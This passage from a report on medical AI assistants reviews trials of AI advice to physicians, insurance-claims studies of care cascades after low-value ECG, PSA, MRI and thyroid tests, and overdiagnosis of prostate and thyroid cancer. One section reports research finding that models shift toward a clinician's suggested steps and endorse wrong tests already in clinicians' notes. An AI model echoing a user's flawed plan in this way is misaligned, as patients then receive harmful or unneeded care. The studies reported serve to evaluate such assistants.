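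The share of plans that followed the recommended practice rose from 50.5 to 70.0 percent, mainly because physicians added diagnostic tests, treatments, counseling and referrals. Adherence rose most on specialist cases, from 30.2 to 60.4 percent, where physicians had most often left something out. Physicians didn't accept every suggestion. One rejected a suggestion to start thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test.

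In 4.0 percent of the scenarios, the physician added an inappropriate test or treatment after seeing the AI's advice, and in 3.5 percent the physician dropped a required test. Both rates are low, but counting only "inappropriate" care can miss unneeded care, because a test can be reasonable to order and still have almost no chance of helping the particular patient. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that this kind of grading also penalizes omissions more than extra tests or referrals.

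The grades also don't reflect many of the changes physicians made. Physicians revised 168 of the 200 plans (84 percent), but the grade rose in only 25.5 percent of scenarios and fell in 3.0 percent. So in at least 111 scenarios, the physician changed the plan and the grade stayed the same. Some of those changes may have improved plans that already had the top grade, and others may have been tests that made no difference. Measuring the effect on the amount of care would require counting and pricing the orders in both versions of each plan, as Aran's team did.

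It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI, because no control group revised its plans without it. People often think of something to add when they reread a plan. If rereading alone had raised adherence to 60 percent, it would have accounted for about half of the gain. Google funded the study, and its Gemini models generated the scenarios, gave the advice and graded the results, although the grader's ratings exactly matched physicians' ratings on 89 percent of a set of AI-written plans.

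Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier trial with a control group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025. They randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through up to five difficult cases with or without GPT-4, and both groups could use their usual references. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 percent on the experts' rubrics and the others scored 35.7 percent, a difference of 6.5 points after statistical adjustment. Access to GPT-4's advice therefore changed what physicians wrote.

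It's less clear that the plans were better for the patient. The graders gave points for every reasonable answer and deducted none for wrong ones, so a physician could copy extra tests from GPT-4 without risking a lower score. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers alone could explain the higher scores.

Physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, which suggests that they used much of its advice. In contrast, in an earlier trial on diagnosis by Goh's group, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent, while physicians with access to it scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

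One possible explanation is that physicians find it easier to add a test than to change their minds. Accepting a better diagnosis means giving up the one they already believe, while an extra blood test fits into almost any plan. If so, physicians would follow advice to add care more often than advice to cut it, and an assistant that recommended both equally would still increase the amount of care. The two trials used different cases and rubrics, and neither tested this explanation. A trial could test it by having an assistant suggest additions and deletions of equal merit.

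### Decisions in working clinics

Physicians in these experiments had time to read the advice, and nobody had to pay for the tests. Advice had much less effect on clinicians treating real patients at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. These clinicians could click a button in the electronic record to get suggestions from GPT-4o based on their notes. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these encounters from mid-2024. The advice had no observable effect on the clinician's decisions in 917 of them (62 percent).

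Clinicians changed something in the other 552 encounters, most often the treatment plan. They revised the tests in 98, under 7 percent of all encounters reviewed. This is the closest thing to a real-world figure for how an assistant's advice affects testing, and it is low. It covers tests removed as well as added, and it isn't an uptake rate, because the study does not report how many responses suggested a new test. Uptake was below 7 percent if every response suggested one, but could have been about a third if only one in five did.

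Clinicians followed at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of 115 cases (58 percent), while by the researchers' count they acted on only 22 percent of the beneficial advice. When the researchers audited the harmful responses that reviewers had rated as major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who follows such advice is doing what they had already planned to do, so the assistant has failed to prevent the error but didn't cause it.

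Assistants are prone to this kind of agreement. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models published hospital cases, first alone and then with an expert clinician's reasoning, and told them to do their own analysis both times. The share of responses that matched at least three of the clinician's suggested next steps rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent. GPT-4o, the model in the Kenyan clinics, moved furthest toward the clinician's suggestions. So if an assistant has read the clinician's plan before giving advice, a match between the advice and the final orders is weak evidence that the advice influenced them. A better method is to record the clinician's plan before the advice appears, as the Google study did, and to compare it with plans that other clinicians revise unaided.

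Which recommendations people follow can matter more than how many they follow. Suppose 10 of the 60 people whose assistant recommended a thyroid test need it. One group of doctors orders the test for 8 of the 10 who need it and 10 of the 50 who don't. A second group orders it for 3 of the 10 and 15 of the 50. Uptake is 30 percent in both groups, but the first group misses 2 people who need the test, while the second misses 7 and tests 5 more people who don't need it. An evaluation therefore has to measure uptake separately for needed and unneeded recommendations. The Kenyan study comes closest to doing this, but it sorts advice by whether it was harmful, and most unneeded tests are not harmful enough to count.

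### Whether anyone had the test

None of these studies shows whether the tests took place. Bean's participants were not ill, and the patients in the Google and Goh studies were written cases. The Polish respondents reported only that they had requested tests. The Kenyan patients were real, but the reviewers judged what clinicians had documented, and the study does not report how many of the revised tests the patients had. It also lacked a comparison group, though a cluster-randomized trial of nearly the same system has since followed.

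An assistant's advice to get a test leads to a test only if the patient mentions the advice to a doctor, the doctor orders the test, and the patient goes. If half of patients mention it, doctors order the test for a third of those, and four-fifths of those patients go, about 13 percent of the recommendations end in a test. Those shares are guesses, and if each could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, the result could range from under 1 percent to 51 percent. The same assistant could therefore cause hardly any extra testing or a great deal, and measuring its recommendations more precisely would not narrow that range.

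Some tests that an assistant prompts would have happened anyway at the next checkup a year later. A study with three months of follow-up would count such a test as induced, while one with two years might find no difference in the total number of tests. Testing earlier can still help the patient if it finds a treatable disease sooner, or harm them if it leads to a cascade of follow-up tests and procedures for something that would have gone away by the next visit.

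## How one test leads to others

Several research groups have used insurance records from hundreds of thousands of people to trace the care that follows tests doctors ordered without a clear reason. Their results are the best available guide to the care that would follow an unneeded test prompted by an assistant. They may understate the amount of that care, because a patient who asked for a test might press harder for follow-up than one whose doctor ordered the test out of habit.

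### How a cascade study works

A cascade study tries to separate the care that a test set off from the care that would have happened anyway. The study of Medicare wellness visits by Ganguli and colleagues went through these steps:

1. Choose an index test and find people with no apparent reason to have it. The researchers chose ECGs, urine tests and thyroid blood tests. They excluded people with a relevant chronic disease in the past year, a relevant symptom or illness within a week of the visit, or any of the three tests in the previous six months. Only a tenth of the 753,094 people with a wellness visit remained.
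2. Find similar people who did not have the test. These were the other patients in the same group. A statistical model adjusted for age, sex, region, local income, other illnesses and the other two tests.
3. Fix a follow-up period. It lasted 90 days and started eight days after the visit for everyone.
4. List the events that could plausibly follow. Two physicians agreed on a list for each test, covering laboratory tests, imaging, procedures, visits, hospital stays and new diagnoses.
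5. Subtract the comparison group's rate of these events from the tested group's rate. The difference is the number of events attributable to the test.

Deciding when to start counting is hard because people who had no test have no test date. Ganguli's team counted from the visit, which both groups had. Studies of back pain lack such a date. *Time to Service and Its Relationship with Outcomes in Workers*, a review of research on injured workers, describes one solution, which was to count the medical costs of workers without an MRI from 14 days after the injury. A badly chosen date can make two groups look different even if the test changed nothing.

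### Routine tests at Medicare checkups

Nearly 19 percent of these healthy patients had at least one of the three tests.

| Index test | Events per 100 tested people | Events per 100 untested people | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) | Added spending per tested person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ECG | 27.4 | 21.8 | 6.1 (4.8 to 7.5) | $9.62 |
| Urine test | 29.8 | 21.2 | 5.4 (4.2 to 6.5) | $7.46 |
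| Thyroid test | 9.0 | 8.8 | −1.0 (−1.7 to −0.3) | $0.02 |

Fewer than a quarter of the events after an ECG were attributable to it, so a study without a comparison group would have overstated its effect more than fourfold. Only 15 percent of the people who had an ECG had any event.

The most common extra events after an ECG were procedures (1.9 per 100 people), imaging (1.6) and visits (1.3). After a urine test, they were laboratory tests (1.7) and visits (1.3). The added spending was less than half the $23 price of an ECG but nearly twice the $4 price of a urine test. Of the three tests, the urine test was the cheapest and led to the most added spending relative to its price. These figures exclude hospital stays, which were too rare to estimate well.

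The thyroid test showed no cascade. Its difference is slightly below zero, which could mean that a normal result reassures people, but more likely means that the tested patients were a little healthier in ways not captured in the model. The study had little chance of detecting what usually follows an abnormal thyroid result, because its main analysis did not count repeats of the index test and its data did not include prescriptions filled at a pharmacy. A patient who started long-term thyroid hormone treatment because of a borderline result might therefore have had no recorded event.

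### ECGs in Ontario and before eye surgery

A Canadian study found about twice as much follow-up after routine ECGs as the Medicare study did. In *Association of Low-Value Testing With Subsequent Health Care Use and Clinical Outcomes*, Bouck, Calzavara and colleagues (2020) matched 122,843 low-risk adults in Ontario who had an ECG around a yearly checkup with the same number who did not. Their average age was 50. Within 90 days, the ECG group had 5.5 more echocardiograms (ultrasounds of the heart) per 100 people, 4.5 more stress tests, 1.9 more cardiology visits and 0.15 more cardiac catheterizations, which include angiography. In total, that is about 12 extra services per 100 people, compared with 6 events per 100 in the Medicare study.

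Differences in when counting started could explain part of this gap. In Ontario, it started the day after the ECG for tested patients but 31 days after the checkup for untested ones. If a doctor heard a murmur and ordered an echocardiogram, an untested patient's scan would often happen before counting started. If the doctor also ordered an ECG, the same scan could count as part of a cascade. This makes the Ontario figure too high. The Medicare figure may be too low, because counting started eight days after the visit and missed some of the earliest follow-up.

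Early follow-up matters because the extra care after a test can peak quickly. In *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019) found that it peaked within two weeks of an ECG in patients about to have cataract surgery. Good evidence shows that routine testing before this low-risk operation doesn't make it safer, yet 12,408 of the 110,183 patients, none with known heart disease, had an ECG first. Those who had the ECG had between 5.1 and 10.9 extra events per 100 people over 90 days. The lower figure rests on the assumption that any further heart tests before the operation were also routine preparation, and the higher one includes many of them as part of the cascade.

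The added spending came to $565 per patient, about ten times the price of the ECG. This is hard to reconcile with only 11 extra events per 100 people, since each event would have cost about $5,200, compared with about $160 in the wellness-visit study. The cataract figure includes hospital stays, but there were only 0.15 extra cardiac stays and 0.33 extra treatments per 100 people. Even at $50,000 each, they would account for less than half of the $565. Total Medicare spending was also $1,707 higher in the ECG group, far more than the listed events cost. The researchers suggest that either the cascades spread into areas they hadn't listed or the tested patients had greater medical needs. Greater needs would explain both the high spending per event and the gap in total spending.

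National cost estimates call for similar caution. *Right-Sizing Testing Before Elective Surgery for Patients With Low Risk*, from October 2025, cites $18 billion a year for low-value tests before surgery and the cascades that follow. *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare*, from August 2025, puts Medicare's annual spending on 47 low-value services of all kinds at only $3.6 billion. The two estimates cover different patients, and the Medicare figure is for the services themselves, but the gap is still large enough to need explaining. Avoiding a test also saves less than its price because the scanner and staff still have to be paid for, as *Beyond Imaging Overuse* (2026) points out.

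### Prostate tests

A prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test measures a protein in the blood that can be raised in men with prostate cancer, but also in men without it. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends against using it to screen men aged 70 and over. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening*, studied 384,058 men of that age who had the test. Within a year, 63 percent had at least one follow-up service, usually another PSA test, and 5.5 percent had a biopsy. For every dollar spent on the first test, insurers and patients spent about $6 on follow-up.

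That ratio can't be compared with the ECG figures, because the researchers did not subtract what untested men spent on the same services. Two-thirds of the follow-up spending was for prostatectomies, operations to remove all or part of the prostate. Without them, the ratio falls to about $1.90. Some of the men might have had the operation anyway, perhaps because of trouble urinating. Kim and colleagues did use a comparison group to study total health spending, which rose by $310 less in tested men than in untested men. The tested men may have differed from the others in ways the records did not show, so this probably doesn't mean that PSA tests save money.

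*Assessment of Care Cascades Following Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing Among Veterans* (Pickering, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) followed 300,393 male veterans aged 75 and over for six months. All could get care through either the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs its own hospitals and clinics, or Medicare. For each follow-up service, the study subtracted the comparison group's rate from the tested group's rate.

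| Extra services per 100 tested men | Tested at the VHA | Tested through Medicare |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repeat PSA tests | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| Urology visits | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| Other visits for a raised PSA or prostate cancer | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Biopsies | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| All services | 31.2 | 39.3 |

The extra services cost $24.50 per man tested at the VHA and $35.90 per man tested through Medicare, or roughly 1.1 to 1.6 times the price of a PSA test. These costs exclude surgery, so they are most comparable to Kim's ratio without prostatectomies, which is $1.90.

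In a direct comparison, men who had a PSA test through Medicare had about 10 more later services per 100 men than those tested at the VHA, almost all of them urology visits. Pickering and colleagues suggest that doctors outside the VHA may refer patients to urologists more readily, or that urologists there may be easier to see. About half of the repeat PSA tests among men first tested through Medicare took place at the VHA. VHA doctors may have been checking an abnormal result, or they may not have known about the first test.

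### MRI for back pain

Most new back pain gets better without treatment, and scans often show worn discs that are unrelated to the pain. *The association between early MRI and length of disability*, a systematic review, includes a 2015 study by Shraim and colleagues of US workers with back pain. Those who had an early MRI were disabled for an average of 13.7 days longer than those who did not. The analysis adjusted for injury severity, but doctors may still have scanned the workers who were in the most pain.

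The analysis also adjusted for back surgery, and this adjustment may have hidden part of the effect. If an MRI shows a bulging disc and a surgeon operates because of it, the operation is part of the cascade. Adjusting for surgery removes the extra days of disability that such an operation causes from the estimate.

Surgery probably matters more than anything else in this cascade. *Expenditures and Health Care Utilization Among Adults* (Kim, Vail and colleagues, 2019) followed nearly 2.5 million US patients with new back or leg pain. The 1.2 percent who had surgery accounted for 29.3 percent of all costs over 12 months. On average, they cost about 34 times as much as patients who did not have surgery, so even a small rise in the surgery rate after early scans would cost more than many extra visits.

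But scanning more people doesn't always lead to more care. *Routine versus needs-based MRI in patients with prolonged low back pain* compares patients who all had an MRI with patients at a clinic where clinicians ordered one when they saw a need. The first group needed a median of 3 visits instead of 4, finished treatment 45 days sooner, and were not referred for surgery more often. They saved about €200 each on visits, which covered the €190 of additional scanning. These patients had been in pain for a long time, so a scan could settle a question that would otherwise have taken the clinic several visits. The result is weak evidence about scans in the first few weeks of pain, when most patients are about to get better anyway.

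### Harms that billing records miss

Claims data show what insurers paid for, but not whether a patient spent a month expecting to have cancer. They can also record follow-up tests but miss the delay in treatment. IPM Newsroom's *How a clinician’s desire to be thorough can cause a harmful spiral* describes a patient whose unnecessary test before surgery led to further tests, including two CT scans. He was cleared for the operation six months after he first sought help.

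In their survey of US internists, Ganguli and colleagues also asked about these harms. They invited 991 physicians, and 87 percent of those whose answers they analyzed had seen a cascade harm a patient.

| Type of harm to patients | Physicians who had seen a cascade cause it |
|---|---:|
| Psychological harm | 68% |
| Burden of treatment | 65% |
| Financial burden | 58% |
| Physical harm | 16% |

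These figures show how many physicians had ever seen each harm, not how many patients suffered it. A study of claims is most likely to detect physical harm, which is the least common of the four.

Cascades also use up clinicians' time. Sixty-nine percent of the physicians said cascades had wasted their time and effort, and more than a fifth said incidental findings led to phone calls with patients at least weekly. Physicians reported harm to themselves or the patient in 82 percent of their most recent cascades that found something important, compared with 87 percent of those that did not.

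The survey relied on physicians' memories, and they probably remember a hidden cancer or a serious complication better than a pointless repeat blood test, so it may overstate both dramatic benefits and harms. Fewer than half of the eligible physicians responded, and those with bad experiences may have been more eager to respond.

### Why doctors pursue doubtful findings

In a second survey, Ganguli's team gave the same physicians written cases. According to MDLinx's *99% of doctors have faced this diagnostic dilemma*, 62 percent said they would order further tests when they had no evidence to guide them. The physicians also described their own most recent cascade, and 41 percent of those who had pursued the finding did not give its clinical importance as a reason. This group's most common reasons were again local norms and fear of a lawsuit.

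Tradeoffs' *Pain, Fear and Waste* (2022) describes the 41 percent as doctors who believed the next test was not medically important. That may overstate their view, because a doctor who gives local custom as the reason might not know whether the finding matters. More than half of the physicians in the first survey knew of no guideline for the finding they had most recently pursued.

Fear of lawsuits seems out of proportion to their number. About a fifth of the physicians had ever been sued, and roughly 2 percent had been sued for failing to follow up an incidental finding. But doctors rarely face consequences for ordering an unnecessary scan, whereas missing a cancer may bring a lawsuit and years of regret.

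Experience does little to correct this. A third of the physicians said a cascade that found something important had made them more likely to order the same initial test again, and nearly a third said a fruitless one had made them less likely to. The two effects are about equally common even though fruitless cascades happen more often. Thirty-one percent of physicians saw a fruitless cascade at least monthly, while 15 percent saw a useful one that often.

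Few of the physicians thought that changing payment for doctors or patients would help, although doctors may not judge their own incentives well. Two-thirds wanted laboratory and radiology reports to include evidence-based advice on what to do next. An assistant could offer similar advice to patients, who in the US have had immediate electronic access to their results since 2021, as Ganguli notes. Patients may be content to wait if the assistant tells them that a slightly abnormal value is probably harmless, but they will probably ask for more tests if it lists every disease that could explain the value.

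### Whether the test caused the care

People who have unneeded tests may differ from those who don't. Some like to have everything checked and would have had more scans and visits anyway. Others gave their doctor a reason for concern that was never recorded. Either difference would make a cascade look larger than it is.

Deaths help check whether the tested and untested groups were alike, because an unneeded test should hardly change the number of deaths within a year. Bouck and colleagues found no difference in deaths for ECGs. But 0.21 percent of people who had a routine chest X-ray died, compared with 0.11 percent of those who did not. Follow-up surgery can't explain this, because there were more extra deaths than extra lung operations. Doctors probably ordered some of these X-rays for people who already seemed unwell. The study also covered Pap tests, which screen for cervical cancer,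 in women outside the recommended ages. Women who had one were less likely to die, so they were probably healthier to begin with. Even after careful matching, the tested group can evidently be either sicker or healthier than the untested group.

It is possible to calculate how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain a result completely. If tested people are *R* times as likely to have a follow-up service, the hidden factor would have to be linked to both the test and the service by a risk ratio of at least

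*R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

In Ontario, people who had an ECG were 4.35 times as likely to have an echocardiogram. To explain that difference entirely, an unmeasured factor would have to make both tests about eight times as likely. A patient's preference for medical care probably doesn't have that large an effect, but a doctor's unrecorded suspicion of heart disease could. In the Medicare study, the rate of events after an ECG was only about 1.3 times the comparison rate, so a factor that made both the ECG and the events 1.9 times as likely would be enough. The Ontario result is harder to attribute to such a factor, although the formula doesn't account for the different starting dates.

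A 2025 Australian trial provides stronger, randomized evidence about a later step in the chain. *Health Services and Economic Impacts of the Limit of Detection* reports on emergency departments that switched, at randomly assigned times, to a strategy for ruling out heart attacks early. The strategy used troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Among patients with a very low first troponin result, the share who had an exercise stress test fell from 17.9 to 10.2 percent after the switch. One patient in this group had a blocked artery opened before the switch, and one did after it. Unlike the healthy people in the other studies, these patients had come to an emergency department, but the trial shows that a hospital can reduce follow-up testing by changing what its doctors do after a reassuring result.

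Even if a test did cause the later care, some of that care was useful. If the 68-year-old's ECG revealed atrial fibrillation, the cardiology visit and the new diagnosis would both count as cascade events. The Medicare study found about one extra new diagnosis for every 11 or 12 other extra events after an ECG, but its data could not show which diagnoses helped the patient. In Ontario, there was no difference in deaths after a year, but a year is too short to rule out that testing prevented later strokes.

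A low rate of follow-up can also be a bad sign. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* (2026) examines patients in whom doctors found possible tumors by chance. Emergency departments sent 72 percent of them straight home, and most discharge summaries contained no follow-up plan. A study that measures cascades by counting follow-up care would record this missing care as a smaller cascade.

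Most of these figures come from the United States, where Medicare pays many doctors for each service. Cascades also occur in Ontario's public system, so Medicare's payment method can't fully explain them, although many Ontario doctors are also paid per service. The same veterans had different amounts of follow-up depending on which health system tested them, and cascades before cataract surgery were slightly more likely in areas with more cardiologists. US rates, and especially US prices, would be a poor guide for a clinic whose patients can't easily see a specialist.

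### Which tests lead to the most care

Repeats of the same test have to be separated out before comparing index tests, because some studies counted them and others did not.

| Index test | Follow-up | Extra repeats per 100 people | Other extra events per 100 people |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PSA, veterans tested through Medicare | 6 months | 13.3 | 26.0 |
| PSA, veterans tested at the VHA | 6 months | 12.3 | 18.9 |
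| ECG, Ontario checkup | 90 days | not counted | 12.0 |
| ECG before cataract surgery | 90 days | 1.8 | up to 9.1 |
| ECG, Medicare wellness visit | 90 days | not counted | 6.1 |
| Urine test, Medicare wellness visit | 90 days | not counted | 5.4 |
| Chest X-ray, Ontario checkup | 90 days | not counted | 3.0 |
| Pap test, Ontario checkup | 180 days | 52.8 | 2.2 |
| Thyroid test, Medicare wellness visit | 90 days | not counted | −1.0 |

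PSA tests lead to the most further care, even allowing for their longer follow-up, and ECGs come next. The Pap test would rank first if repeat tests counted, because more than half of the women had a second one within six months. But only 1 percent had a colposcopy, the usual closer examination after a worrying result, and some of the second claims may have been late bills for the first test. Early MRI for back pain has no comparable rate, but its effect on surgery could make it the most expensive test.

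A ranking by number of events counts a phone consultation the same as a catheterization. Routine ECGs led to 0.15 extra catheterizations per 100 people both in Ontario and before cataract surgery. Serious complications occur in 1.7 percent of angiographies, so about 1 in 40,000 people tested would have one. That is far fewer than the 5 in 10,000 estimated earlier for exercise ECGs. If an assistant led to a million routine ECGs in healthy people, about 1,500 people would have an extra catheterization and about 25 would have a serious complication. At the Ontario rate, about 55,000 would have an extra echocardiogram.

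The tests that assistants most often add are largely missing from this evidence. Of the five blood tests that models added most in Aran's comparison, only the thyroid test appears in the table. Ganguli and colleagues considered complete blood counts and metabolic panels, which 16 and 21 percent of their patients had, but could not link later care to them reliably enough. Some follow-up is to be expected, because a comprehensive metabolic panel reports 14 values and laboratories usually set each normal range so that about 5 percent of healthy people fall outside it. If the values were independent, 51 percent of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result. The true share is lower because some of the values are correlated, and doctors ignore many slight abnormalities, so the cascade from a routine panel could range from negligible to larger than the one from an ECG.

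## How extra testing produces overdiagnosis

Some cascades end in overdiagnosis, which becomes more common as doctors test more people with more sensitive tests. Overdiagnosed patients then get treatment that cannot benefit them.

### Harmless disease is common

About 10 percent of people die with a small, undiagnosed papillary thyroid cancer, the most common kind of thyroid cancer, according to autopsy studies cited in *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* (Francis, Davies and colleagues, 2026). Thyroid cancer kills fewer than 1 in 100,000 Americans a year, so nearly all of these tumors must be harmless. A doctor feeling a patient's neck will miss most of them, but an ultrasound can show nodules only a few millimeters wide. Since 2000, the rate of thyroid ultrasounds in the US has risen more than fivefold. The rate of CT, MRI and similar scans, which can show a thyroid nodule by accident,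 has risen more than tenfold.

Medical AI assistants could add to overdiagnosis, since the models in Ariel's experiment often recommended unneeded ultrasounds for small thyroid nodules. An ultrasound can lead to a needle biopsy, and the biopsy can lead to a diagnosis of thyroid cancer. Most patients with that diagnosis have surgery.

Whether a cancer is harmless also depends on how long the patient will live. The average Englishman's chance of dying within 15 years is 10 percent at age 50, 49 percent at 70 and 89 percent at 80, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis* (Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues, 2026). A prostate cancer that would take 12 years to cause symptoms is therefore a threat to most men of 50 but not to most men of 80.

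### Why no one can identify the overdiagnosed patients

A doctor could know that a patient was overdiagnosed only by knowing what would have happened without the diagnosis. Brentnall and colleagues describe a study that could show this, though it would be unethical. Researchers would test men for prostate cancer, hide the results from them, and wait to see who died of something else without ever getting a diagnosis.

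Doctors usually treat the cancer, and then no one can tell whether it would have caused harm. Ten years after an operation, a patient whose cancer was harmless and a patient whom the surgery cured are both well, and both may believe the test saved their lives. Overdiagnosis can be confirmed only in a patient who goes untreated and dies of something else before the cancer causes symptoms.

### Why survival rates rise when nobody lives longer

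Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. If symptoms lead to the diagnosis at 67, he survives three years after diagnosis. If a test finds the cancer at 62, he survives eight years and counts as a five-year survivor, although he still dies at 70. The five years between the two diagnoses are the lead time.

Harmless cases raise the survival rate further. If 40 of 100 people with a dangerous cancer die within five years, five-year survival is 60 percent. If testing then finds harmless cancers in another 300 people, the same 40 deaths among 400 patients give a survival rate of 90 percent.

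*Cancer Statistics in Korea*, by Park, Jung and colleagues, reports that five-year relative survival for thyroid cancer in South Korea rose from 94.5 percent in the mid-1990s to 100.1 percent for 2018 to 2022. Relative survival compares patients with the general population, so taken literally, the latest figure means that patients with thyroid cancer live very slightly longer than other people. The cancer can't be the reason. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that people with high incomes had more thyroid screening and more diagnoses. These people tend to be healthier anyway, which is one likely explanation for the high survival figure.

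Better treatment also raises survival, so a rising survival rate isn't evidence of overdiagnosis either. Deaths from the cancer in the whole population are a more reliable guide, because neither lead time nor harmless cases can change their number.

### Estimating overdiagnosis from a screening trial

In a randomized screening trial, researchers invite one group for a test and don't invite the other. At first the invited group has many more diagnosed cancers. It should then have fewer new diagnoses for some years, because the test has already found cancers that would have been diagnosed in that time. If every cancer would eventually have been diagnosed without the test, the two groups' totals end up equal. Any excess that remains in the invited group after a long enough wait is overdiagnosis.

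Brentnall and colleagues applied this method to CAP, a British trial that invited men for a single PSA test between 2001 and 2007. After 15 years, 708 of every 10,000 invited men had been diagnosed with prostate cancer, compared with 694 of every 10,000 in the control group, an excess of 14. The screening test had found 119 of the 708 cancers. The excess is about 2 percent of all the cancers diagnosed in the invited men, or about 12 percent of those found by the screening test.

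| Denominator | Number per 10,000 men invited | The excess of 14 as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found by the screening test | 119 | 12% |
| All cancers in the invited group | 708 | 2% |
| Men who had the test | about 3,300 | 0.4% |
| All men invited | 10,000 | 0.14% |

All four percentages are correct. A man with a newly found cancer would want the 12 percent, while a man deciding whether to have the test would want the 0.4 percent. An assistant that quoted the wrong one could easily frighten or reassure either man too much. The 12 percent is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 0 to 27 percent.

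The length of follow-up matters even more. Five years after the test, the excess equaled about 80 percent of the cancers found by screening. It fell to 40 percent after ten years and 12 percent after 15. A researcher who stopped at five years would have mistaken a great deal of lead time for overdiagnosis. Even 15 years may be too short, because the excess was still shrinking.

*The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults*, a 2026 review, reports a similar pattern in Finland. Overdiagnosis was 2.3 percent in a group of men followed for 14 years, and 10.3 and 15.4 percent in groups followed for ten years, although the reviewers rated this evidence very uncertain. These percentages appear to use all cancers as the denominator, so they should be compared with CAP's 2 percent.

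### How much prostate cancer is overdiagnosed

CAP's 12 percent leaves out deaths from other causes. When Brentnall and colleagues added ordinary English death rates, they estimated that a cancer found by screening a man at 50 had a 16 percent chance of otherwise staying undiagnosed for 15 years. The chance was 24 percent at 64, 32 percent at 70 and 58 percent at 80. If the 68-year-old is a man and a PSA test finds cancer, the chance is therefore a little under a third.

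A model made for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government on screening, gives much higher figures of 28 percent at age 50 and 82 percent at age 70. Brentnall and colleagues call these substantial overestimates. Longer follow-up would probably not bring the estimates closer. Some cancers that stay hidden for 15 years would still come to light later, so if the rest of the method is right, the share that would never come to light must be below 32 percent at age 70.

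The trial estimate could still be too low. Between 10 and 15 percent of the control group had PSA tests in the first ten years, which would hide some of the excess. Brentnall and colleagues calculate that in an extreme case this could raise the 12 percent to 20 percent. Repeated screening would also find cancers earlier than CAP's single test did. But many men now have an MRI before a biopsy, which reduces the detection of low-grade cancers. The trial makes 82 percent hard to believe for a single test at age 70, but it is weaker evidence about testing a man every few years.

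The largest trial of repeated testing covered 162,236 European men aged 55 to 69. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 23 years the screening group had a 30 percent higher rate of prostate cancer diagnoses and a 13 percent lower rate of death from the disease. *Variation in harms and benefits of prostate‐specific antigen screening for prostate cancer* reports that the excess in diagnoses was 41 percent after 16 years. The excess may fall further, since half of the men had at most eight years of follow-up after their last screening test.

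Screening prevented one death from prostate cancer and led to about 12 extra diagnoses for every 456 men invited. Nobody knows how many of the 12 were overdiagnoses, but the program clearly produced both overdiagnosis and longer lives. The balance changes with age. An earlier analysis of the trial found no reduction in prostate cancer deaths among men aged 70 to 74, who are also more likely to be overdiagnosed.

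### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

*Beyond Overdiagnosis* (2026) notes that no randomized trial has shown that thyroid cancer screening works. Researchers have therefore had to rely mainly on population trends, comparing the number of diagnoses with the number of deaths. If diagnoses rise sharply and deaths barely change, most of the extra cancers were probably harmless.

South Korea has had the sharpest rise in thyroid cancer incidence. Its national cancer screening program, begun in 1999, didn't include the thyroid, but ultrasound was cheap, and women often had their thyroid scanned during breast screening visits. The counts up to 2019 come from Jung, Bae and Park, in *Re-Increasing Trends in Thyroid Cancer Incidence after a Short Period of Decrease*, and the latest from Financial News (2026).

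| Year | New thyroid cancers in South Korea |
|---|---:|
| 1999 | 3,407 |
| 2012 | 44,748 |
| 2015 | 25,523 |
| 2019 | 30,676 |
| 2023 | 35,440 |

After adjustment for age, new cases rose from 6.5 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 48.4 in 2022, while deaths went from 0.4 to 0.3. The 43 percent fall in new cases between 2012 and 2015 is also strong evidence of overdiagnosis, because a real epidemic of a slow-growing cancer would hardly recede that fast. The fall coincided with a public debate about unnecessary screening, although it had started before the debate peaked in 2014.

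Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea*, examined the records of 5,796 patients and found that tumors smaller than 20 millimeters made up 94.4 percent of the increase in thyroid cancer diagnoses between 1999 and 2008. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body hardly increased. But 62 percent of the increase was in "regional" cancers, which had reached nearby lymph nodes or tissue just outside the thyroid. Doctors normally treat such spread as a sign of danger, yet the death rate did not rise with these diagnoses.

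A simple estimate treats the 1999 rate as what would have happened without extra testing. The excess is then 41.9 of 48.4 cases, or 87 percent. The estimate counts any real increase in the disease as overdiagnosis and misses any overdiagnosis already happening in 1999.

Francis and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with a simulation of the US population that allowed for a real increase in risk. They estimate that 72 to 94 percent of papillary thyroid cancers diagnosed between 1991 and 2019 were overdiagnosed. For the lower figure, they assumed that every untreated tumor immediately spreads to distant parts of the body, which is deliberately pessimistic. However, they counted a cancer as overdiagnosed if the patient would not have died of it. That includes tumors that would have grown until the patient had trouble swallowing, which the stricter definition used here excludes. The share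 of cancers that would never have caused any symptoms must therefore be lower than their estimate, by an unknown amount.

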